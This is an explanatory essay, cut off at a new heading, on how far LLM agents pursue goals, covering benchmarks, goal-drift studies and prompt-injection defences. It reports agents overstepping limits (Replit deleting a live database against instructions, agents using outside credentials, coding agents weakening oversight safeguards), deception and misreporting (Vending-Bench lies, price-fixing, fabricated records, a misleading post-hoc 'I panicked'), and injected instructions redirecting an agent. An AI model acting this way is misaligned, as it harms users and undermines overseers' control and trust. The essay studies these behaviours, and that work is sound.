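If the format of a prompt can affect whether a model acts, it might also affect how well the model pursues a goal. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, tested this in conversations. In ordinary chat, the model's replies are assistant messages and its partner's replies are user messages. In the tool version, the model replies by calling a function named "interact", and the partner's reply comes back as the function's result. Both versions use the same model, goal and permitted actions, with no extra training.

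The researchers used four kinds of conversation:

- In role-played social situations, the model had a private goal, and GPT-4o scored how well it achieved it on a scale from 0 to 10.
- In emotional support, another model rated the conversation from 0 to 4.
- In persuasion, the model asked its partner to give part of a $2 payment to charity.
- In haggling, the model tried to buy an item at a target price. Its margin was 1 if it paid that price, and 0 if it paid the midpoint between its own target and the seller's or reached no agreement.

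The researchers ran Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash three times on every assignment in each version, totaling 15,678 conversations. One ordinary-chat version had reasoning switched off, and another had it on but dropped the earlier reasoning after each reply. The tool version kept earlier reasoning, which could have explained any improvement, so the researchers added 2,613 ordinary conversations with Qwen that also kept it. They couldn't do this for DeepSeek, which keeps earlier reasoning only when it is calling tools.

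| Outcome and model | Chat without reasoning | Chat with reasoning | Chat with earlier reasoning kept | Tool version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal, Qwen | 7.92 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Social goal, DeepSeek | 8.02 | 8.09 | – | 8.41 |
| Emotional support, Qwen | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Emotional support, DeepSeek | 1.50 | 1.72 | – | 1.92 |
| Donation, Qwen | $0.63 | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
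| Donation, DeepSeek | $0.66 | $0.67 | – | $0.69 |
| Buyer's margin, Qwen | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Buyer's margin, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.38 | – | 0.51 |

The tool version had the highest average on every outcome. DeepSeek's gain in donations was about two cents, within the usual variation between runs, but the gains in haggling were large. Qwen met or beat its target price in 28.8 percent of negotiations, up from 13.2 percent in chat with reasoning, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 7.2 to 16.0 percent. Keeping the earlier reasoning explains only a small part of Qwen's improvement in haggling and none of its improvement elsewhere.

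The negotiations also looked more strategic. Opening offers in the tool version were lower than in chat with reasoning by 3.7 percent of the listing price. The buyer then conceded more, but the final price was still lower by about 2 percent of the listing price. This comparison covers only listings where both versions reached a deal every time. The model used 42 to 82 percent fewer reasoning tokens per decision in the tool version across the four kinds of conversation, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the result.

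Chen and colleagues also looked closely at three emotional-support scenarios. In the tool version, the model asked for and received a new detail in 13 of 18 conversations, and in seven of those it used the detail to give concrete help in its next reply. In chat with reasoning, it got a new detail in two conversations and didn't use it this way in either. The researchers chose these scenarios because the tool version had done especially well in them, so the counts illustrate a possible change but don't measure how often it occurred.

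Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool format lets models apply what they learned from multi-step tool use. The format may also change how a model treats the other person. Developers train models to help the user, and in ordinary chat the seller's words arrive in the user's messages, so the model may give way too easily. When the same words arrive as the result of a function call, the model may treat them as information and bargain harder. The study didn't test this second explanation, which fits the haggling task better than the emotional support task, where the model is supposed to help its partner.

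JSON itself is unlikely to be the cause. The prompts suggest that the ordinary-chat versions also had to write structured replies, and other studies have found that JSON can lower accuracy. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), accuracy in choosing tools rose from 69.1 to 87.5 percent when models wrote "yes" or "no" next to each tool's name instead of producing JSON. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) reports replicating this result with 14 models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found that newer models did at least as well when they wrote their calls as code, and up to 18.8 percentage points better on chains of 12 or more calls. These studies measured whether models made the right calls, not whether they pursued a goal.

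The results also make it harder to treat goal-directedness as a property of the model. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, Qwen was not fully using its abilities in ordinary chat, because it did better in a different format with the same goal and permitted actions. Everitt and colleagues used one format throughout their own tests, so they couldn't have detected this. Chen and colleagues tested only two models, and other models played all the partners, so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

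### Which signs of a goal the tests found

Everitt and colleagues tested persistence by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed when it reached a certain height. The models could then give up or start again. Those with higher goal-directedness scores generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. The researchers warn that weaker models sometimes repeat an action because they are stuck in a loop, which can look like persistence.

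The evidence on stopping is weaker. In the role-played social situations, Qwen itself ended 77.9 percent of conversations in the tool version and 52.4 percent in chat with reasoning. For DeepSeek, the figures were 73.6 and 41.9 percent. But these figures don't separate conversations a model left because it had achieved its goal from those it left because it had given up.

None of the three studies tested whether an agent adjusts when its actions start to have different effects. In the rotated grids, the target moved but "up" still moved the agent up. Researchers could swap the effects of "up" and "down" partway through a run, or tell the agent that it no longer needs to reach the target. Without such tests, it is hard to rule out that the agent is following a large set of habits, and many different goals would fit the same moves. The tasks were also too short to show whether an agent keeps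 its goal over hours of work.

### From text actions to function calls

In the first two studies, software read the models' actions from ordinary text instead of using function calling the way deployed products do. Everitt and colleagues had models write short commands in angle brackets, and Arghal and colleagues had theirs write a small JSON object naming a direction. The models had no tool schemas and didn't use the special call format they had learned in training.

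However, the agent loop is the same. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compared agents that wrote their actions as text with agents that used tool calls, and found that the mixture of actions was similar in both and differed more between models. This suggests that a model that checks too little when it writes text commands will probably also check too little when it calls functions. GPT-5-mini's failures in AppWorld are consistent with this.

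The size of the effects is less likely to carry over to deployed agents. Chen and colleagues found that the native tool format could improve results without any change to the model, and developers now train models on long tasks in that format. The block and grid studies may therefore underestimate how well current agents pursue a given goal. The studies also gave agents few actions and a single, clearly stated goal, whereas a deployed agent may have hundreds of tools and a user who hasn't said exactly what they want.

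## How far do agents pursue goals in long tasks and real use?

A long programming job can take hundreds of tool calls, whereas reaching the target on a small grid takes a few dozen moves at most. During the job, the agent has to keep working toward the same outcome while its first plan fails, new faults appear and its earliest results drop out of the context. The best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can finish comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

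### METR's time horizon

A model's 50 percent **time horizon** is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needed one hour and another needed four, the task would count as two hours long. Each agent makes six attempts at every task. Software scores the attempts, and METR's staff review any that look like cheating.

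METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human working time, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A long task has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count only as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. An agent can't plan every step of such a task in advance, so long tasks give better evidence than short ones that it adjusts to circumstances. Each adjustment could still be a habit, such as rerunning the tests after every repair.

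### From hours to a working week

In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is so wide partly because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they take humans instead of measuring it. The model could also do most of the tasks in the collection, which left little evidence of the task length at which its success rate fell to half.

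In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. In May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks, so the one-week figure is less exact than it sounds.

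The human times are uncertain for the shorter tasks too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for this uncertainty. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error that affected all the human times in the same direction could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

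METR also says the horizons might be too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does the same work every day and so probably take longer.

Each doubling of a model's time horizon can reflect a different gain in ability, even if the estimated doubling time is accurate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

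### What success half the time means

Few employers would hand over a week's work on a coin toss. The curve also predicts many failures on tasks much shorter than the horizon. Suppose that h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration:

| Human working time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

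On this curve, the agent's success rate is at least 80 percent only for tasks of about 71 minutes or less. It reaches 99 percent for tasks of about 20 seconds, but the curve is unreliable that far from the middle. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If this agent attempted ten separate one-hour tasks and the results were independent, it would have about a 13 percent chance of completing all ten.

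The failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent success rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent loses track of half its tasks at random, because many are tasks it can either do reliably or not at all.

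### Passing the tests and doing the work

METR's scoring also favours tasks that a program can check. In an earlier study, METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real problems in open-source software. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's reviewers then read 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so the 38 percent matters less than the gap, which makes it unclear what the agent was working toward. An agent trying to pass the tests would make many of the same calls as one trying to write code that the maintainers could use. They would differ on the parts that no test covers, such as documentation. Poor work on those parts might mean that the agent was aiming only for the tests, or that it didn't know what the maintainers expected.

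The November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The standard is high, and a model can miss it while still following the assignment from beginning to end.

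### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies can also measure how often agents finish the work that employees actually give them. OpenAI did this for its own researchers in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

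| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

These estimates come from records of ordinary work, not from an experiment. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the basic method. An AI classifier, itself an agent, examined the tasks that researchers had delegated and judged whether each had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It used an updated version for the comparison between March and October.

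Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the estimates too high or too low. If an agent clearly succeeds at 40 of 100 tasks and clearly fails at 40, with the other 20 uncertain, the reported success rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

A bigger difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose a team splits its delegated tasks evenly between monitoring and serving code. At OpenAI's rates, its agents would succeed 52 percent of the time. If the team learned from experience and made four-fifths of the tasks monitoring, the same agents would succeed 68 percent of the time. OpenAI warns that the increase since March may partly reflect changes of this kind. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate.

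The requirement that nobody intervened makes these figures more useful for judging goal-directed action. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The gap between monitoring and serving code is also suggestive, because monitoring probably involves repeating similar checks and familiar responses. Learned habits could therefore account for much of the 79 percent.

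Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's data contradict forecasts based on METR's horizons. Naam estimated that by 1 September the leading models should have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, and calculated that this was 133 times the figure inside OpenAI, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. A rough check, fitting METR's type of curve to the two October percentages, gives a similar 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours.

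Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from Epoch's index, not a METR measurement, so the ratio of 133 is unreliable. But even the 50 percent horizon of about two hours is far below a working week. Part of the gap must come from differences between the tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a known way to check the result, and most of their lengths are based on people who succeeded. A researcher's request may be vague, depend on a conversation the agent never saw, or turn out to be impossible. People would fail at some of those requests too, and nobody has published an 80 percent horizon for OpenAI's researchers.

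The two sets of figures are compatible if agents are good at reaching a well-defined outcome but much worse at working out which outcome someone wants. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a related complaint from OpenAI researchers who were interviewed, who criticised the agents' research judgement.

### Running a vending machine for a year

Most of these tasks have an end point, but someone running a business has to keep deciding what to do next. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench* to test this in simulation. An agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. A run can last thousands of calls, and the agent can keep notes outside its context.

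Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first tests, finishing with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with less than the original $500, and every model had some runs that collapsed. In one of these, Claude treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. When it couldn't stock the machine, it concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, and Claude reported the charges to the FBI as a crime.

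The agent ran the business sensibly until its mistake about the delivery. Afterwards it kept responding to events, but in ways that could no longer earn money, though it only needed to wait for the stock. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such collapses and when the context filled up, so forgetting the instructions is unlikely to be the main explanation. The model seems to have built each step on its own earlier text, including the mistake.

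Later models mostly stopped collapsing. Andon Labs' second version of the test lasts a simulated year and scores models on their final bank balance. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, compared with the previous best of about $5,500.

Some of the model's methods were dishonest. It told a customer that a refund was on its way, then decided not to send it because the payment would reduce its balance. It lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it organised a price-fixing agreement. These actions look more goal-directed than anything in the earlier collapses, because each was clearly connected to the final balance and the model wrote out that connection in its reasoning.

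The agent was following instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, which explains part of this behaviour, and the scoring did not penalise lies. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model recognised the simulation, and a model that lies in what it takes to be a simulation won't necessarily lie elsewhere. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat real customers, though it is good evidence that the model can choose actions for their effect on a distant outcome.

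In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and told it to make a profit. It lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. In a second phase with newer models and better tools, weekly losses had largely stopped by December 2025, though staff could still talk the agents into bad deals.

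Anthropic suggested that the first model gave in so easily because its training had made it too willing to help. If so, it did have something like an aim in the shop, but pleasing customers often outweighed its assigned goal of making a profit.

### Means that nobody requested

An agent that takes a step nobody asked for can look as if it has a goal of its own, because a person who wants a result may do the same. The agent may also have made a mistake, misread an unclear request or had access to something it should not have been able to reach. Two well-known incidents from 2025 are hard to interpret for these reasons.

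In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs it could get delivered. Operator bought a dozen through Instacart for $31.43, including fees, without his approval. OpenAI had designed Operator to request confirmation before a purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

Operator's purchase is better evidence of a missing check than of determined pursuit of a goal. Operator may have treated getting eggs delivered as the goal and taken the last step needed to achieve it, but $31.43 is a poor result for an agent looking for the cheapest eggs. Shopping tasks also usually end at a checkout, so a model trained on them could continue to that point simply because its training tasks did. The request was slightly ambiguous as well, since people who ask someone to find them some eggs often want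 the eggs bought.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent ran a command that wiped a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty results and panicked. Many news reports repeated this, but it is poor evidence of the cause. The model wrote the explanation afterwards in reply to an angry user, and "I panicked" is a likely thing for a model to write in such a reply.

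Deleting the records served no obvious goal. The agent used an ordinary command for updating a database during development, so it was probably trying to repair an apparent fault or repeating a routine step. Either way, it broke a clear instruction, but that instruction was only text in the context, with no barrier to enforce it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which would prevent the same damage whatever the agent was trying to do.

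Lemkin also complained that the agent had filled the application with invented people after he repeatedly told it not to make up data. This fits goal pursuit better than the deletion does, because made-up records can make a broken application look finished. That would serve the goal of appearing to succeed, which is not what Lemkin wanted.

Tests, unlike single incidents, can measure how often agents use resources from outside their assigned environment. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, reported by Help Net Security in November, agents used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios with Claude Mythos 5, compared with 3.1 percent with its successor, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the environment's barriers, so neither figure is an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to state that it suspected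 a test, which may explain part of the drop. If the rest of the drop is real, a model's use of outside resources depends on more than its ability, because the newer model did it less.

Similar behaviour has occurred outside tests. EconoTimes describes an October 2026 OpenAI report on two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent might do this because a safeguard was blocking its task, which would be a clear case of choosing an action for its effect. It might also do it because the model had learned to loosen checks that keep failing, as programmers often do.

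An evaluator could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the safeguard no longer blocks the task, an agent that was removing an obstacle should leave it alone, while one with a habit of loosening checks may weaken it anyway. The evaluator could also add a permitted route, such as asking an engineer for access. The Rundown AI relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Lemkin's agent would have needed to go no further than that before asking for approval.

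## Can an agent lose its goal or be given another one during a task?

An agent's goal can also change partway through a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to keep the team's outdoor meetings dry all summer. After moving a dozen rainy Thursday meetings to Friday, the agent might start moving them in dry weather too. Researchers call this **goal drift**, a departure from the original goal over time. An outsider might also send an invitation containing an instruction to email the guest list to a stranger, and the agent might obey it. This is **prompt injection**, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The user might also change the goal by writing in July that everyone would now rather meet indoors on Thursdays, and the agent should then stop moving meetings.

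An agent that ignored every new instruction would be safe from strangers who tried to redirect it, but useless to a user who needed to change the task. Users therefore need an agent that can accept their changes as well as keep its goal.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments for an invented firm. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new share prices and used tools to buy and sell. Its goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each stock served only one of these goals, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

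For 30 quarters, the agent also received messages that favoured the other goal, such as news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. None of them directly told it to change its goal. The researchers measured drift as

GD = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure)

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that served its assigned goal. If pressure reduced this share from 80 to 60 percent, the drift was 0.2. Negative results counted as zero.

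When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Calling it the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable response to a loose instruction, since a human manager might also listen to the fund's stakeholders unless told not to. The stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more than the weaker ones when the goal was profit.

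In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers measured drift over the next ten quarters. The agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs. The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

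Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the instructions were far back in the context. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and drift mostly fell sharply. When they replaced the agents' earlier actions with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of sentences. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. But an agent that copies nonsense can't trade at all, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing the competing goal. Most of the correlations behind the copying explanation were also not statistically significant.

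### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted, while the older GPT-4o mini still did. The prompt was even more explicit than the original study's strict prompt, so the results don't show how the newer models would handle a loosely stated goal.

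The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. This could matter for harnesses in which one agent continues another's work, because a strong model may continue a weaker one's mistakes.

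Some of these failures were partial. After a planned switch of goals, many models put new money into stocks that fit the new goal but kept existing holdings that did not. Unclear wording explained much of a similar problem with GPT-5-mini. The problem disappeared when the prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings.

Most of the models recovered better in a second simulation, in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room queue. It received messages urging it to put the sickest first. An agent that follows these messages may be rejecting its goal rather than losing track of it.

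Menon and colleagues also tested a legitimate change of goal. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. No new message announced the change, so in the altered context the agent appeared to have been disobeying its system prompt from the start. The models would probably have switched more reliably if a user had typed a new instruction.

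The models in this study are now about a year old, and the strongest current ones may inherit less drift.

### How tool results can redirect an agent

Prompt injection can work through a single tool result, without a long history. If an outsider wrote one of the entries in Friday's calendar, a call that fetches the calendar puts the outsider's words in the same context as the user's request. Ordinary calendar software would display those words without acting on them. A language model has to read them to do its job, and nothing in the architecture prevents it from treating them as a request. Role markers label the text as a tool result, but the model's tendency to give such text less authority comes from training.

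OpenAI knew of this problem when it launched plugins in March 2023. It said its testers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails and misuse information they received. When it released function calling that June, OpenAI mentioned a working demonstration in which data from a tool caused a model to take unintended actions.

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined 268 ChatGPT plugins from June 2023 and a few later ones. They read the plugins' descriptions and specifications, then tried out the ones that looked risky. They counted six that could take control of a ChatGPT session, 12 that could capture requests meant for another plugin, and 35 that could collect excessive user data. The researchers didn't carry out any attacks, and they note that some of these risks could come from bugs or poor design.

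One plugin, which helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, included an instruction to always reply in English. When a user enabled it, ChatGPT replied only in English for the whole session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. The effect was harmless, but the plugin's supplier had changed how the model handled unrelated requests. OpenAI told the researchers that the issues they reported didn't pose a security risk to the platform.

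### How often attacks succeed now

Companies now publish attack success rates for their models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's August results, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives its October results. "Indirect" attacks arrive through outside content, such as web pages and tool results. VentureBeat reports May results for Anthropic's models, and The Decoder reports later ones for Claude Opus 5.

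| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, through chat | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, without safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |

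These percentages come from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Few web pages contain an attack, so the percentages also don't show what share of pages would hijack an agent.

A single-attempt success rate understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. According to VentureBeat, in February a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, 200 of them would almost always succeed, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

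Results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. A low rate may therefore mean only that the testers missed the attacks that work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4, during long business tasks. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but its tasks are closer to real office work than short tests are.

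Agents have become harder to hijack, but it can still be done. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*, 2025).

### What protections prevent, and what they cost

The simplest rule is to connect an agent only to trusted sources. This keeps out tools made by attackers, but a trustworthy email tool still delivers messages from anyone. A strict version of the rule would stop the agent from reading the open web or a stranger's invitation, which users often need it to do.

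Developers can instead train the model to trust some parts of its context more than others. This preserves more of the agent's usefulness but only makes successful attacks less likely. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A model that distrusts tool results too much could also fail when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a document.

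Limited permissions reduce the damage when the model follows an attacker's text. An agent that can only read the calendar can't cancel a meeting, whatever an invitation contains, but it also can't move one for the user. OpenAI accepted this kind of tradeoff in 2023, acknowledging that its code interpreter could do less without internet access.

An attacker can steal private data from an agent that has access to it, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents that theft, but not other damage, such as deleted files. The Agents Rule of Two covers more cases by also counting the ability to change something. The meeting agent reads invitations from outsiders, has access to a private calendar and can change it, so under this rule it would have to give up one of those abilities or work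 under supervision.

More elaborate designs also involve a trade-off. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a safeguard for groups of agents that pass work to each other. No attack succeeded against it on one benchmark, but on another, the agents' task success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent had its own safeguards.

User confirmation can stop a harmful action just before it happens. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI check that detects when an agent may be about to send private data to an outsider. The check shows the user exactly what the agent would send and blocks the action unless the user approves. Confirming takes time, and people may approve a dangerous action anyway, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did.

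An agent's explanation can make a bad request look reasonable. The security company Reco planted an instruction in a customer record, and Claude Fable 5 followed it by looking up an unrelated company's sales records, even though its system prompt had told it to ignore instructions in such records. The model told the user that the lookup would avoid interfering with an existing deal. Someone asked to approve the lookup might well have agreed.

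### What redirection implies about goals

An agent with such changeable behaviour may still have a goal. An office assistant who skilfully carries out a forged memo from the boss has a goal but is wrong about who wrote the memo. Similarly, a redirected agent could be pursuing what it takes to be the latest instruction, or could still be trying to serve the user under a false belief about what the user wants.

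Fable 5 explained the lookup as part of the user's task, which fits the last possibility. However, like the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked, this explanation may not give the real cause. What the trading agents wrote about their goals may be unreliable for the same reason. At the end of the hardest runs, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal close to the competing one. It may have adopted that goal, or it may have inferred it from the record of its own purchases.

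Steady behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of a goal either. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent under pressure can keep acting in line with its assigned goal just by repeating its earlier choices. In Menon and colleagues' tests, the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its old goal after the system prompt changed. But when a user message contradicted the system prompt at the start of a run, the model usually followed the user. It may have given later text in the context more weight than the system prompt, which would explain both results.

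An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing the circumstances after the agent has been redirected. Suppose a user asks a test agent to find a dry time for a meeting, and a calendar entry from an outsider contains a harmless instruction to hold it in Room 5. Once the agent starts to follow that instruction, the researchers change one thing:

| Change | No stable goal | Pursuing the latest apparent instruction | Serving the user, but mistaken about the source |
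|---|---|---|---|
| Room 5 is busy at the chosen time | Repeats the failed booking or drops it | Looks for a time when Room 5 is free | Looks for a dry time when Room 5 is free |
| The meeting is already in Room 5 | Tries to book it anyway | Leaves the booking alone | Leaves the booking alone |
| A log shows that an outsider wrote the instruction | Shows no consistent change | Keeps trying to get Room 5 | Stops trying and returns to the user's request |

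The log must identify only who wrote the instruction. If the log also contained an order to ignore it, an agent that always follows the latest instruction would turn back too. Researchers should also run the test with the user asking for Room 5 directly, to check that the agent can deal with a busy room.

This comparison wasn't possible in either trading study, because buying the matching stocks always served the same goal. Attack success rates don't answer the question either, since they measure whether the attacker got the intended result, not how the agent would have responded to an obstacle.

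## Does the goal belong to the model, the prompt or the whole system?

In the meeting example, the user's request states the outcome, the model chooses the calls, and the harness keeps the process running and stores what has happened. If the system has a goal, it could come from any of the three.

People began arguing about this as soon as ChatGPT could use tools. On 24 March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced plugins, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) noted online that OpenAI had cut its code interpreter off from the internet for safety, but had also partnered with Zapier to let ChatGPT perform more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. One person replied that the model "is not an agent and has no goals". Another person agreed about the model but added that it can settle into states in which it simulates something with goals, and gave the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which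 had threatened to expose a user's personal information.

### A model that plays characters

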